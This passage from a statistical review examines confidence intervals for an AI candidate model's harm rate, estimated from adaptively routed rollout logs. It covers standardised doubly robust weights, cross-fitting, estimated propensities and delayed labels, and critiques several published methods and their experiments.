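So far σₜ has been known. In a real log the developer has to estimate it, and the formula shows what that takes. Write πₜ(X) for the propensity that the router would have given request X at moment t. If the harm predictor has learned the true harm probability p(X) exactly, the variance of the doubly robust score is

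σₜ² = E[ p(X)(1 − p(X)) / πₜ(X) + (p(X) − θ)² ]

The first part comes from randomness in the label and is larger when the candidate answers only a small share of such requests. The second comes from differences in risk between requests.

The expectation is an average over all the requests that might have arrived at moment t, but the log contains only the one that did. The developer estimates this average by applying the router snapshot saved at that moment to many other requests.

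The weight on a score may depend on the history but never on the request being scored. The shortcut of weighting each score by the square root of its own logged propensity works in the running example, where every request has the same propensity at a given moment, but it badly biases the estimate when the router treats kinds of request differently. Suppose half the requests are about coding and never get an unsafe answer, while the other half are medical and get one 0.4% of the time, so the true harm rate is 0.2%. If the router gives the candidate 50% of coding requests and 2% of medical ones, the square roots are 0.71 and 0.14, so coding requests count five times as much. The estimate then centres on 0.4%/6, or 0.067%, a third of the true rate.

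### The feasible version

Kato solves this by assuming a second set of N requests, drawn from the same stream but independent of the log. These requests need no answers or harm labels, so they are easy for an AI developer to obtain. Without such a set, Kato holds back part of the log. The variance estimate for request t uses the formula above, but replaces p with the fitted predictor fₜ, θ with an early estimate θ̃ₜ₋₁, and the expectation with an average over the N separate requests.

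Kato's general version needs two regressions, one for the mean outcome and one for the mean of its square. Harm labels are 0 or 1, so Y² equals Y and one regression is enough. The estimated variance of a label is then fₜ(X)(1 − fₜ(X)), which can't be negative as long as the predictor returns probabilities, whereas two separately fitted regressions can give a negative estimate.

The early estimate θ̃ₜ₋₁ creates an apparent circle, because the method needs an estimate of the harm rate to compute the weights that produce the estimate of the harm rate. Kato breaks it by proving that the weighted average approaches θ even if the variances in the weights are wrong, provided they stay within bounds. A first pass can therefore use any reasonable weights. For a 0/1 harm label the whole procedure runs as follows:

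1. For each request t, compute the score Γₜ with a predictor fitted only on earlier records.
2. Average the scores up to each request with equal weights. This gives the sequence θ̃₁, θ̃₂ and so on.
3. For each t, load the router's snapshot πₜ and compute gₜ, the average of fₜ(X)(1 − fₜ(X))/πₜ(X) + (fₜ(X) − θ̃ₜ₋₁)² over the separate requests. If gₜ is below a small positive floor, replace it with the floor.
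4. Compute θ̂ = Σ(Γₜ/√gₜ) / Σ(1/√gₜ) and report θ̂ ± 1.96 · √n / Σ(1/√gₜ).

With 100,000 logged requests and 10,000 separate ones, carrying out step 3 literally takes a billion evaluations of the router's rule. A developer can avoid most of them by refitting the predictor and updating θ̃ only periodically, since gₜ changes only when one of its ingredients does. Luedtke and van der Laan suggest reducing computation in the same way, by fitting on a few growing portions of the data.

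### An extra term in the printed variance formula

The formula in step 3 corrects the one that Kato prints. For a policy πᵉ that may choose among K versions, the second part of the variance should be (Σₐ πᵉ(a | X)·f(a, X) − θ)², where the sum runs over the versions. Kato subtracts θ and squares separately for each version, then adds the results. If the policy always serves the candidate, each of the other K − 1 versions contributes (0 − θ)², so Kato's formula is too large by (K − 1)θ².

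The excess hardly matters for a harm rate. With four versions and θ = 0.2%, it is 0.000012, while the true variance is about 0.02 at a 10% share. But a developer could equally record safe outputs as 1 and estimate the share of safe outputs, 99.8%. The true variance would be the same, but the excess would be 3 × 0.998², or almost 3, and the interval would be about 12 times too wide. The error is cautious, but it would make the method useless. It would also make the weights more equal, because it adds the same large constant to every variance.

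### The floor can matter a great deal for rare harms

Kato calls the floor a technical term and allows any sufficiently small value, which is right in the limit. But in a log of rare harms, the floor alone sets the weights until the candidate produces its first harmful output. The estimated variance is exactly zero until then, because a predictor that has seen only safe answers typically returns 0 for everything and θ̃ is also 0. If the candidate receives 10% of requests and has a 0.2% harm rate, its first harmful output takes 5,000 requests on average.

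Suppose the floor is 0.0001 and the first harmful output arrives at request 5,000. The weight until then is 100, although it should be 7. Even if every later variance estimate is perfect and the router then cuts the new model's share of requests, that one output adds 0.10 percentage points to the estimate, while the computed standard error is only 0.032 points.

Luedtke and van der Laan require the true variance divided by the estimated variance, averaged over the log, to approach 1. Here the average is about 11, so the interval is too narrow by a factor of about 3.3. Kato suggests discarding some early records because the first fitted predictors are unstable. Discarding them would also help here, as would setting a floor on the estimated variance, near the smallest value the developer considers plausible, or first training the predictor on tests from before the rollout.

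### What the guarantee assumes

Kato's theorem for the feasible version keeps the conditions described earlier: known routing rules, a fixed deterministic policy to evaluate, overlap, an unchanging stream of requests and a random draw that uses no hidden information. Outcomes must also be bounded, as 0/1 labels always are, and the separate requests must come from the same stream as the log. Two further assumptions concern the fitted quantities:

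- **A consistent harm predictor.** For every kind of request, fₜ approaches the true probability p as the log grows.
- **A consistent variance estimate.** gₜ approaches σₜ² as the log and the separate set grow, and it stays above a positive floor.

Standardising each term removes the need for the router's propensities to converge, but it requires a consistent harm predictor instead. The average score is unbiased without one, and the derivation with known σₜ does not assume one. The requirement arises because the formula for σₜ² gives the variance of a score built with a perfect predictor. If the predictor stays wrong, the actual scores can have a different variance, in which case dividing by gₜ does not standardise them.

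The gap can be large when the router is better than the predictor at identifying risky requests. Suppose one request in ten is risky, with a 2% chance of an unsafe answer, and the rest are harmless. The router has learned to give the candidate only 2% of the risky requests and 50% of the others. The harm predictor can't distinguish the two kinds and returns 0.2% for every request, which is correct on average. Then gₜ is 0.002 × (0.1/0.02 + 0.9/0.5), or about 0.014, while the true variance is about 0.10, because all the harmful outputs occur where the weights are 50. The interval is too narrow by a factor of 2.7, and in a long log it would cover the true rate about 53% of the time instead of 95%.

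This worry is realistic. A router that learns from harm labels is likely to behave this way, and a predictor trained on the candidate's 15 or so harmful outputs after a cut is unlikely to learn which requests are dangerous. Kato cites earlier results that several flexible regression methods become accurate on data from certain bandit algorithms, but only in the limit.

*Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by defining σₜ as the standard deviation of the score with the predictor in use, however poor. The weights are still 1/σₜ, and the predictor must converge, though not necessarily to the correct answer. This definition is safer for rare harms and leaves the rest of the derivation unchanged.

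### Kato's experiments did not measure coverage

Kato tested the method on eight public classification datasets, including handwritten digits and land cover, treating each class as an action that a bandit can choose. The logging rule gave 30% weight to a uniform random choice and 70% to an adaptive rule. In one set of runs, the adaptive rule followed a random walk and never settled. The other set used an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm, which picks the option with the highest plausible reward and does settle. Kato repeated each experiment 20 times and reported mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth.

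Kato never counted how often an interval contained the true value, so the tests provide no direct evidence about the error bars. Twenty repetitions would also have been too few to tell 95% coverage from 85%.

The experiments also depart from the theory. The theorem covers only deterministic policies, but the evaluated policy was a mixture of a classifier's predictions (70%) and uniform random choice (30%). Kato trained the classifier on the same log used to evaluate the policy, so the policy was not fixed in advance either. The size of the logs is unclear. The main text gives 1,000 records but also describes a variant that discards the first 1,000, which would leave none. The appendix gives 2,000.

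The main results put the standardised estimator almost level with the unweighted average of the same doubly robust scores. These are the mean squared errors:

| Dataset | Random walk, standardised | Random walk, unweighted | UCB, standardised | UCB, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| satimage | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.043 |
| pendigits | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.095 | 0.084 |
| mnist | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.098 | 0.097 |
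| dna | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| letter | 0.128 | 0.119 | 0.452 | 0.854 |
| sensorless | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.077 | 0.083 |
| connect-4 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 3.484 | 2.363 |
| covtype | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.066 | 0.060 |

Standardising gave the lower mean squared error on five of eight datasets under the random walk, the case the method is designed for, and the two estimators' errors never differed by more than 0.009. If the errors are roughly normal, a mean squared error from 20 repetitions is uncertain by about a third, so this is a tie. Under UCB, the standardised estimator had the lower error on three of the eight. The tie gives little support to Kato's claim of better accuracy, but it doesn't count against the method, whose purpose is a valid interval.

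The connect-4 result under UCB is much stranger. The standardised estimator had an error of 3.48, while a pure regression estimate, which averages the predictor's outputs and ignores propensities, had an error of 0.11. In another setting, with more random exploration and a different regression method, the errors were 40.4 and 0.14. If the rewards are 0 or 1, as is usual when researchers turn classification data into a bandit problem, the true value lies between 0 and 1, so always guessing one half would give an error of at most 0.25.

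The reported error for the unweighted estimator on Connect-4, 2.36, corresponds to a typical miss of 1.5, and Kato doesn't explain it. Large weights can't be the cause if the design is as described. Connect-4 has three classes, so the uniform part of the logging rule keeps every propensity at or above 0.1, and no weight can exceed 8. For a policy fixed in advance, the plain average of 1,000 scores with these weights would have a standard deviation of at most about 0.08, so ordinary sampling noise can't produce a typical miss of 1.5.

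Bibaut and colleagues provide better evidence for weights of 1/σ. They did measure coverage, on 57 datasets, and it was close to the nominal level when they used their own estimate of σₜ.

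## Which data may train the harm predictor and the variance estimate?

The standardised interval relies on two fitted quantities, the harm predictor and the variance estimate. Fitting either one on the wrong records can shift the estimate or make the interval too narrow. The usual protection is sample splitting, which means fitting on some records and computing the estimate on others. The name covers three practices, and they do different jobs on an adaptive log:

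| Practice | What the analyst fits | Records used for fitting | Proof for an adaptive router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kato's sample splitting | Variance estimate | Requests from the end of the log, without their labels | Yes, if requests are independent |
| Forward cross-fitting | Harm predictor | Earlier blocks of the log | Yes |
| Ordinary cross-fitting | Harm predictor | All other parts of a shuffled log | No |

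### Holding out later requests to estimate σ

If a developer has no separate set of requests for computing the variance estimate gₜ, Kato proposes splitting the log at a point fixed in advance. The analyst takes the scores from the records before the split and only the requests from the records after it, ignoring which version answered those requests and whether the answers were safe.

This seems to break the rule that a weight may depend only on the past, since the weight on request 100 now depends on requests that arrived much later. It works for four reasons:

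1. If requests are independent draws from one population, the later requests carry no information about the earlier requests, draws or labels. (The later labels and choices of version do carry such information, because the router reacts to what it has seen.)
2. Adding the later requests to the history therefore leaves the mean error of every earlier score at zero.
3. Given this enlarged history, gₜ is a known number, so dividing an error by √gₜ keeps its mean at zero.
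4. The early records alone determine the router's rule πₜ and the predictor fₜ. The later requests are new to both, so the average over them approaches the true expectation as their number grows.

The held-out records can't also contribute scores. Once the history includes request s, the mean error of its score is p(Xₛ) − θ, which is zero only if that request has average risk. If the average used past requests instead, the weights would still depend only on the past. But the router and the predictor have already learned from those requests and may behave differently on them than on new ones, so the average could be a poor estimate of the variance.

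In the running example, a half split discards every label from the second phase. The first 50,000 requests, at a 10% share, give a standard error of 0.063 percentage points whatever the router does next. The full log would give almost the same standard error, 0.062, if the router then cut the share, but only 0.028 if it raised the share. The split therefore makes the interval more than twice as wide in the runs most likely to end in a release. It also discards later answers that would have partly offset a first phase with unusually few harms by chance. In those runs the half-split estimate averages 0.157%, compared with 0.187% for the standardised estimate from the full log and a true rate of 0.2%.

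The split need not be even. After a rise, holding out only the last 10,000 requests would increase the standard error from 0.028 to 0.030. That many requests are usually enough to estimate the average. For example, if one request in ten carries all the risk, the variance estimate is uncertain by about 3% and the interval's width by about 1.5%. An AI developer can do better by using 10,000 requests that arrive after the rollout ends. These need no labels, and the whole log remains available for scoring.

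### Why must the predictor not see later labels?

Kato's split concerns only the variance. The harm predictor needs its own protection, because it enters every score. In the proof that a score is unbiased, f cancels because the weighted correction has mean p(X) − f(X). That line holds only if f(X) is a constant once the past, X and π are given. Saco justifies treating it as one by noting that the predictor is "fixed under this conditioning", because the analyst fitted it on past data only. If the fit used this request's label or any later one, f(X) is still random at this point and can be correlated with the draw that decides who answers. The mean score then becomes

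p(X) − Cov(f(X), 1[candidate served]) / π

where Cov is the covariance given the past, X and π.

A predictor that memorises its training data can bias the estimate or make its confidence interval far too narrow. In the first 50,000 requests, where the candidate has a 10% share, a very flexible model could return the recorded label for every request the candidate answered. The correction Y − f(X) would then be zero everywhere. If the model returns 0 for all other requests, the estimate averages 0.02%, a tenth of the true rate. If it returns the candidate's raw harm rate for them, the estimate equals that raw rate, which is correct on average when the share is constant. But the scores vary so little that the usual standard error is ten times too small, and nominal 95% intervals would contain the true rate only about 13% of the time. Real predictors memorise less, but those trained on a handful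 of harmful outputs can easily overfit them.

Ordinary cross-fitting prevents this by never letting a record train the predictor that scores it. The analyst shuffles the log into, say, five parts and scores each part with a predictor fitted on the other four. This is enough when records are independent, but an adaptive router can still let a record's label affect the predictor that scores it. In an extreme example with two requests, half of the candidate's answers are harmful. The router sends request 1 to the candidate with probability 1/2, and sends request 2 to the candidate unless request 1 produced a harmful output. The analyst scores request 1 with a predictor fitted only on request 2. This predictor returns request 2's label if the candidate answered request 2, and 0 otherwise.

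- With probability 1/4 the candidate answers request 1 harmfully. It never gets request 2, so f = 0 and the score is 2.
- With probability 1/4 it answers safely. The score is −f, which averages −1/2.
- With probability 1/2 an older version answers. The score is f, which averages 1/2.

The mean score is 1/2 − 1/8 + 1/4 = 0.625, but the harm rate is 0.5. The router's reaction causes all of this bias. If the router always sent request 2 to the candidate, the first score would average 1.5 and the mean would be 0.5.

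### Forward cross-fitting

Forward cross-fitting rules out both kinds of leak by respecting time. In Saco's version, with the steps for a standardised interval added, it runs as follows:

1. Before the rollout, divide the planned requests into consecutive blocks, such as ten blocks of 10,000.
2. Score the first block with a predictor trained before the rollout, or leave the block out. Setting f to zero also works, since a constant cannot leak anything.
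3. For each later block, fit the predictor on the earlier blocks only and save it.
4. Score every request in the block with that saved predictor and its own logged propensity.
5. Compute gₜ with the same predictor, the router's saved rules and an estimate of θ from the earlier blocks.
6. Combine the scores from all blocks into one estimate and one interval.

The analyst may shuffle records within the earlier blocks to choose the model's settings, because those records are all in the past. Choosing the settings by their performance on the whole log would be a leak, and scoring an old log with a safety classifier that the developer has since retrained on incidents from the same rollout would be one too.

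A predictor trained only on earlier blocks is weak at first because it has few harmful outputs to learn from. In the running example, the predictor for the second block would be trained on about 2 harmful outputs from the candidate, and the predictor for the last block on about 15 if the router had cut the candidate's traffic or 48 if it had raised it. A weak predictor reduces precision only slightly when harms are rare and hard to foresee, but it can make Kato's variance estimate wrong, which is another reason to train a first predictor before the rollout.

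### How much damage do leaks do in practice?

Saco compared two analyses in a simulation. Each unit had 20 features and a continuous outcome, and the target was the average difference between two treatments, whose true value was zero. Each unit had an equal chance of either treatment in the first block. After that, the propensity varied between 10% and 90% according to the unit's predicted benefit. One analysis fitted a simple regression to past blocks only. The other, leaky analysis fitted a richer regression once to the entire sample and used it to score the same records. Both analyses weighted the scores equally and based their intervals on the ordinary spread of the scores. Each row of the table summarises 1,000 repetitions.

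| Units | Coverage, past-only | Coverage, leaky | Average length, past-only | Average length, leaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95.2% | 82.1% | 0.653 | 1.864 |
| 500 | 95.3% | 88.7% | 0.429 | 0.398 |
| 1,000 | 94.8% | 92.8% | 0.290 | 0.274 |
| 2,000 | 95.7% | 94.4% | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| 5,000 | 94.4% | 94.1% | 0.126 | 0.124 |

At 250 units, the leaky intervals missed the truth more than three times as often as those fitted only to past data, and the gap was nearly gone at 5,000. But the leaky analysis used both future data and a richer model. Saco didn't test the richer model on past data or the simple one on the full sample, so the table can't separate leakage from overfitting. Overfitting seems to have mattered at 250 units, because the leaky intervals were almost three times as long on average and still missed more often. A few very unstable fits probably inflated that average.

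The recovery at 5,000 units is weak evidence that the same would happen with a harm rate, because those units all had informative, continuous outcomes. A log of 100,000 requests with 15 harmful outputs from the candidate gives a flexible model very little to learn from, and may behave more like the smallest sample in the table than the largest.

A second design is closer to a test of ordinary cross-fitting. Saco used ten features and two common adaptive rules, which updated every 100 units and kept propensities between 5% and 95%. Across both rules and all five sample sizes, coverage was 94.0% to 95.9% for an analysis that used five folds and ignored time order, and 93.9% to 95.8% for past-only fitting. The two approaches also had almost the same biases and interval lengths.

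That result makes sense because each record stayed out of its own predictor, so its label could leak only through the router, and a single outcome barely changes a rule fitted on hundreds of others. The predictors were also plain linear regressions, which have little capacity to fit such a small effect. A router that cuts the candidate's share after one harmful output would be a much harder test, but this design didn't include one. Past-only fitting still looks like the better default, since its intervals were only about 1% longer at 250 units and slightly shorter at 5,000.

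### Should the propensities be estimated as well?

Kato, McAlinn and Yasui (2021), in *The Adaptive Doubly Robust Estimator and a Paradox Concerning Logging Policy*, use the same past-only principle under the name *adaptive-fitting*. Their method refits at every step instead of once per block. It also goes further, replacing the true propensity π with an estimate π̂ fitted on earlier records. The score then has an average bias, for a given request, of

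(p − f) · (π − π̂) / π̂

The bias is zero if either the predictor or the estimated propensity is exact. Otherwise it depends on the product of their errors. If p is 0.2%, f is 0.1%, π is 10% and π̂ is 8%, the bias is 0.025 percentage points. Kato and colleagues prove that their estimator is normal in the limit if both errors shrink quickly enough for their product to vanish faster than the standard error. They also assume overlap and a router that converges to one fixed rule. Standardising each term was meant to remove the need for that convergence.

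Surprisingly, they found that the estimated propensities often gave better results than the true ones. They compared the two versions of the doubly robust estimate in simulations with three options, yes-or-no outcomes and 100 repetitions. The table gives root mean squared errors, with the coverage of nominal 95% intervals in brackets.

| Routing rule | Records | Estimated propensities | True propensities |
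|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound | 250 | 0.061 (93%) | 0.158 (94%) |
| Upper confidence bound | 500 | 0.039 (97%) | 0.078 (92%) |
| Upper confidence bound | 750 | 0.033 (95%) | 0.088 (95%) |
| Thompson sampling | 250 | 0.060 (93%) | 0.110 (88%) |
| Thompson sampling | 500 | 0.038 (96%) | 0.065 (97%) |
| Thompson sampling | 750 | 0.030 (97%) | 0.060 (94%) |

With 100 repetitions, the coverage figures are uncertain by two or three points, so they show no clear winner, but the difference in accuracy is large. The two doubly robust versions have the same variance in the limit, so this difference can't be explained the way similar paradoxes are for plain inverse-propensity estimates, where estimating the propensities can reduce the limiting variance. Kato and colleagues suggest that the true propensities sometimes fall close to zero before the router settles, which produces huge weights,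 and that a fitted model smooths out these extremes.

Their tests on real datasets are weaker evidence. With 1,000 records from an upper-confidence-bound rule, the estimated version had the lower error in four of six settings, but each setting had only ten repetitions. The routing probabilities printed in the main text also add up to 73%, 46% or 19% instead of 100%. If the analysis used those numbers, the propensities it treated as true were wrong.

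For a harm rate, the logged propensities remain the safer choice, because a model fitted on the past lags behind a router that changes suddenly. Suppose the developer in the running example had used no harm predictor and had estimated the propensity at each moment as the candidate's share of all requests so far. After a rise in the true propensity, the estimated propensity would be too low for the rest of the log, and the estimated harm rate would average about 0.32%. After a cut, the estimated propensity would be too high and the estimated harm rate would average about 0.16%, so a candidate that lost traffic for producing harmful outputs would look safer than it is. If tiny propensities are the problem, the router can solve it without this risk by applying a floor before each draw.

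In the same simulations, Kato and colleagues also tested standardisation, using Zhan and colleagues' estimator with weights of the 1/σ kind. Its nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only 61% to 72% of the time. Its errors were similar in size to those of the equally weighted estimate with true propensities, whose intervals had much better coverage, so its intervals must have been too narrow. The paper doesn't explain why. The low coverage conflicts with the near-nominal coverage that Bibaut and colleagues found for their version, which suggests that coverage depends heavily on the details of how σ is estimated.

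### Labels that arrive late

Time order is harder to respect when labels arrive days after the answers. Saco recommends checking that each predictor was trained only on records with lower numbers than the request it scores, but this check can miss a leak when labels are delayed. Saco leaves delayed outcomes to future work.

The safe rule is to train each block's predictor only on labels that had arrived before the block began, in the form they had then. Using only records with lower request numbers is not enough, because later events can change earlier labels. For example, a serious incident at request 60,000 might lead reviewers to relabel 40 of the candidate's early answers as unsafe. If the developer later fits the predictor for requests 50,001 to 60,000 on the corrected labels from the first half, the predictor will reflect what happened at request 60,000 and then be used to score it.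 The rule also excludes labels that were settled at the time of the answer and merely arrived late. Those labels would be safe to use, but a developer can seldom be sure which ones they are. To apply the rule, the developer also needs a time stamp in the log for every label revision.

Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, prove a related result for estimates that an analyst updates as outcomes come in. For the errors to remain a martingale, each prediction must use only information from strictly before the outcome arrives, count as zero until then, and stay fixed afterwards. For a harm label, the analyst would need to know when a report on the candidate's answer would have arrived, even for requests that an older version answered. Nobody knows that, so the doubly robust estimate is generally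 not available in this form while labels are still coming in. The analyst can still use the inverse-propensity estimate, because it involves no predictions.

They applied the inverse-propensity version to a real test of a software release, in which half the devices ran the new software. The outcomes were delayed, because memory leaks can take minutes or hours to crash a device, but the method detected an increase in crashes almost immediately.

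Lindon and Kallus also point out that analysts routinely count an outcome as zero until they see it. This is correct for the question Lindon and Kallus study, which is how much would have been recorded by now if every unit had received the new version. For the harm rate it is wrong and makes the candidate look safer. In the earlier run with 12 harmful outputs before a cut and 2 after it, the standardised estimate was 0.23%. If the last two labels were still pending and the developer counted those outputs as safe, the estimate would be 0.17%. Recent answers are the most likely to lack labels, and after a cut they also carry the largest weights.

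Leaving out unlabelled answers does not solve this if harmful outputs are labelled faster or slower than safe ones. It is better to set a waiting period in advance, long enough for nearly all labels to arrive, and to score only requests older than that.

A developer who can't wait could instead allow for the worst case. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) does this for audits that come back late. It bounds the difference between the estimate from returned labels and the estimate from all labels. The bound is the number of pending labels divided by the product of the number of observations and a lower limit on the audit probability. This allowance shrinks as results accumulate, provided the delays are bounded, but it is far too wide for rare harms. In the running example after a cut, each pending label could move the unweighted average by 0.05 percentage points, so four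 of them could account for the candidate's entire harm rate.

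## Do other weightings or a single standard error also work?

To estimate σₜ, Kato's method needs the router's saved rules, a second set of requests and a harm predictor that becomes accurate. Later methods need less. Hadad and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues replace σₜ with a quantity computed from the propensities alone, while Bibaut and colleagues estimate it from past records. Saco drops the weights and computes a single standard error from the observed spread of the scores. Saco's theorem is false as stated, although the resulting error is usually small.

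### Weights from propensities alone

Hadad and colleagues study routers that give every request the same propensity πₜ at a given moment, as in the running example. The harm predictor can then be the candidate's average harm rate so far. Once that average is accurate, the variance of a doubly robust score is close to θ(1 − θ)/πₜ. The unknown factor θ(1 − θ) is the same for every request, so it cancels out of a weighted average. Weights proportional to √πₜ therefore standardise the scores without an estimate of σₜ.

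For weights hₜ that depend only on the past, the estimate and its standard error are

θ̂ = Σ hₜΓₜ / Σ hₜ

SE = √( Σ hₜ²(Γₜ − θ̂)² ) / Σ hₜ

The standard error comes from the observed squared errors, not from a variance formula. In the earlier run with 12 harmful outputs before a cut and 2 after, weights of √πₜ with the predictor set to zero give an estimate of 0.228%, the same as before. The standard error is √(12 × 10 + 2 × 50)/22,882, or 0.065 percentage points, and the 95% interval is 0.10% to 0.35%.

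Weights of √πₜ are one member of a larger family. Request t contributes an amount proportional to hₜ²/πₜ to the variance of the weighted sum. Hadad and colleagues fix the total of these contributions at 1 and let each request take a fraction λₜ of whatever remains:

hₜ²/πₜ = λₜ · (1 − Σₛ₍ₛ<ₜ₎ hₛ²/πₛ)

The last request receives the entire remainder, so the total is exactly 1 in every run, regardless of the router's choices. Setting λₜ = 1/(n − t + 1) makes every request contribute equally, which recovers the √πₜ weighting.

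Their preferred choice, *two-point allocation*, aims for a narrower interval by guessing where the router is heading:

λₜ = πₜ/(n − t + 1) + (1 − πₜ) · t^(−α) / (t^(−α) + (n^(1−α) − t^(1−α))/(1 − α))

The first term suits an option that will keep a large share, and the second suits one whose share will decay like t^(−α). Under Thompson sampling, πₜ is the current probability that the option is best, so it is a sensible weight for the two forecasts.

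The formula is a poor guide in a cautious rollout, where equal contributions are safer. A developer may start a candidate at 10% without believing that it will probably lose, but the formula treats the low share as a sign that it will. With α = 0.7, the formula uses about 79% of the variance total in the first half of the running example. Its interval is about 6% wider than the one from √πₜ if the router then cuts the share, and about 28% wider if the router raises it.

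The method's conditions are mild. The propensity can shrink towards zero, as long as it stays above a constant times t^(−α) for some α below 1. The predictor must converge, and either its limit must be the true harm rate or the propensity must converge too.

Hadad and colleagues tested the intervals on three options whose outcomes were uniformly distributed within 1 of their means. Thompson sampling chose among the options for up to 100,000 draws, with each option's selection probability kept at or above t^(−0.7)/3 at draw t. Both kinds of weights gave roughly correct coverage, and two-point allocation gave narrower intervals. The unweighted average of the same scores had much wider intervals for the worst option. Ordinary intervals around the raw average had coverage far below 95% when the options were equal or nearly so.

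When the gaps between options were large, the worst option received only about 50 draws in the longest experiments, yet the bell curve still fitted well. That result doesn't carry over to rare harms. Each of those 50 outcomes was informative, but 50 answers from a candidate with a 0.2% harm rate would contain only 0.1 harmful outputs on average.

Zhang and colleagues standardise whole batches instead of single scores. They divide the difference between two options in each batch by that batch's standard error, then combine the results. They prove that the combined statistic is normal in the limit, even when the router uses the request to choose a model. But each batch must be large enough for its estimated difference to be approximately normal. At a 2% share, a batch of 5,000 requests gives the candidate 100 answers and, on average, 0.2 harmful outputs, so in most batches the candidate's scores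 would have no spread from which to estimate a standard error.

### When the propensity depends on the request

Most routers for language models look at the request before choosing a version, so √πₜ is no longer the right weight. Zhan and colleagues replace it with

hₜ = 1 / √( average of 1/πₜ(X) over requests )

The average is estimated by applying the router's rule at time t to all earlier requests. The formula doesn't use the harm labels, so it can't account for which requests are riskier.

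In the earlier case, one request in ten is risky, with a 2% chance of an unsafe answer, and the rest are harmless. The router might first send the candidate 10% of all requests, then adapt to send it 2% of the risky ones and 50% of the others. The average of 1/πₜ(X) would fall from 10 to 6.8, so the weight would rise by about a fifth. But the true variance of an inverse-propensity score would rise from 0.02 to 0.10, because all the harmful outputs would now come from requests with a 2% share. The correct weight would therefore fall by more than half.

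Zhan and colleagues prove only that their average stays within constant factors of the true variance. To get a normal limit, they add the stability condition that, for every request and version, 1/πₜ(x) divided by its mean over all possible runs approaches 1. The router must therefore end up behaving the same way in every run, which is close to what Kato wanted to avoid assuming. They also require propensities to shrink more slowly than 1/√t and outcomes to stay uncertain for every kind of request. The last condition fails if some requests never get an unsafe answer.

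Their other estimator gives each kind of request its own weight:

θ̂ = Σₜ Γₜ · √πₜ(Xₜ) / Σₛ √πₛ(Xₜ)

The denominator sums the propensities the request would have had at every moment of the rollout. This avoids the bias from weighting each score by the square root of its own propensity alone. In the example with coding and medical requests, the router treats each kind of request the same way throughout, so every score gets a weight of 1/n and the estimate centres on the true 0.2%. However, the normal limit requires a discrete set of request types and a stricter form of the stability condition.

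The simulations used four options, up to 7,000 requests and 100,000 repetitions. The target was the gain from choosing an option for each request instead of using the best single option throughout. When the options differed, intervals from both kinds of weights had nominal coverage and were narrower than those from the plain average. When all options were equal, only the version with one weight per moment reached nominal coverage.

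That success is informative because equal options are the standard case in which routers fail to stabilise. The method probably succeeded because every outcome in the simulation had the same noise variance, which made the average of 1/πₜ(X) almost exactly proportional to the true variance. Harm labels don't have equal noise variance when risk is concentrated in a few requests. The floor in these simulations also shrank like t^(−0.8), faster than the theorem permits, so they tested the method outside its guarantee.

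Another comparison on 86 classification datasets measured accuracy but not coverage. Adaptive weights reduced the typical error on most datasets and halved it on many. These results don't explain the low coverage that Kato, McAlinn and Yasui found for an estimator of this kind.

### Estimating σ from past records

Bibaut and colleagues keep the weights 1/σₜ and estimate σₜ from earlier records, labels included. The difficulty is that the router's rule at moment t has produced only one record, the one being scored. Their solution is to reweight each earlier record so that it represents what the current rule would have produced:

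σ̂ₜ² = mean of rₛDₛ² − (mean of rₛDₛ)², with both means taken over s < t

Dₛ is the score record s would have had under the current rule, computed with the harm predictor from time s. The ratio rₛ is the current rule's probability of choosing the version that answered request s, divided by the probability of that choice under the rule at time s. If the candidate answered, rₛ = πₜ(Xₛ)/πₛ(Xₛ).

With the predictor set to zero, only the candidate's harmful outputs count, and each contributes 1/(πₛ(Xₛ) · πₜ(Xₛ)) to the first mean. In the run with 12 harmful outputs in the first half, the variance estimate just after the cut is 12/(0.1 × 0.02)/50,000, or 0.12. This is higher than the true variance of 0.10 because the first half had two more harmful outputs than the expected 10.

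Using the labels fixes the problem with both Kato's variance estimate and Zhan and colleagues' average. Suppose the first half produced 10 harmful outputs, all from risky requests, and the router then cut the candidate's share of such requests to 2%. The reweighted estimate is 10/(0.1 × 0.02)/50,000, or 0.10, which is correct, whereas Kato's formula gave 0.014. However, an estimate based on 10 harmful outputs is noisy, typically wrong by about a third. The reweighted estimate is also zero until the first harmful output, so it needs a floor, as Kato's does.

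Estimating the variance from past requests can also mislead, because the router may treat them differently from new ones. If the router memorised the exact prompts behind earlier incidents and sent only those prompts elsewhere, the estimated variance would be enormous even though the variance for new requests had barely changed. Bibaut and colleagues rule this out by limiting how complex the router's rules can be. Thompson sampling with a model that has a fixed number of parameters, for example, satisfies their condition.

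They also require the predictor to converge at a certain rate. Even in the best case, the smallest propensity cannot shrink faster than about t^(−1/3), a condition they suspect is stricter than necessary.

Their coverage was near nominal on 57 datasets and better than that of five competing methods. The tests covered four policies, with 10,000 records per run and 64 repetitions. The plain average of doubly robust scores came second. It was furthest behind when the logging rule differed greatly from the policy under evaluation or when the outcome model was poor.

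Bibaut and colleagues report no interval widths, but their design suggests that many intervals were very wide. After a short initial phase, the share of random choices was 0.01 · t^(−1/3), which adds up to about seven random choices in 10,000. Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes, the rule has learned to separate them, and the policy being evaluated always chooses the first class. The noise variance is 1, so σₜ is about 10 · t^(1/6). A 95% interval would then extend about 0.76 on either side of the estimate, although the true value must lie between 0 and 1. High coverage from intervals that wide is weak evidence that the method is precise enough for a harm rate.

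### How these demands compare with Kato's

All four methods need logged propensities, random routing, an unchanging stream of requests and a predictor fitted only on the past. They differ in these respects:

| Method | Weight on each score | How fast propensities may shrink | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kato | 1/√gₜ | Not at all | Predictor and variance estimate both become correct |
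| Hadad and colleagues | √πₜ or two-point | More slowly than 1/t | Same propensity for all requests at a given moment; predictor becomes correct or propensity settles |
| Zhan and colleagues, one weight per moment | 1/√(average of 1/πₜ(X)) | More slowly than 1/√t | Router behaves alike in every run; predictor settles |
| Bibaut and colleagues | 1/σ̂ₜ | About t^(−1/3) at best | Router's rules are not too complex; predictor settles |

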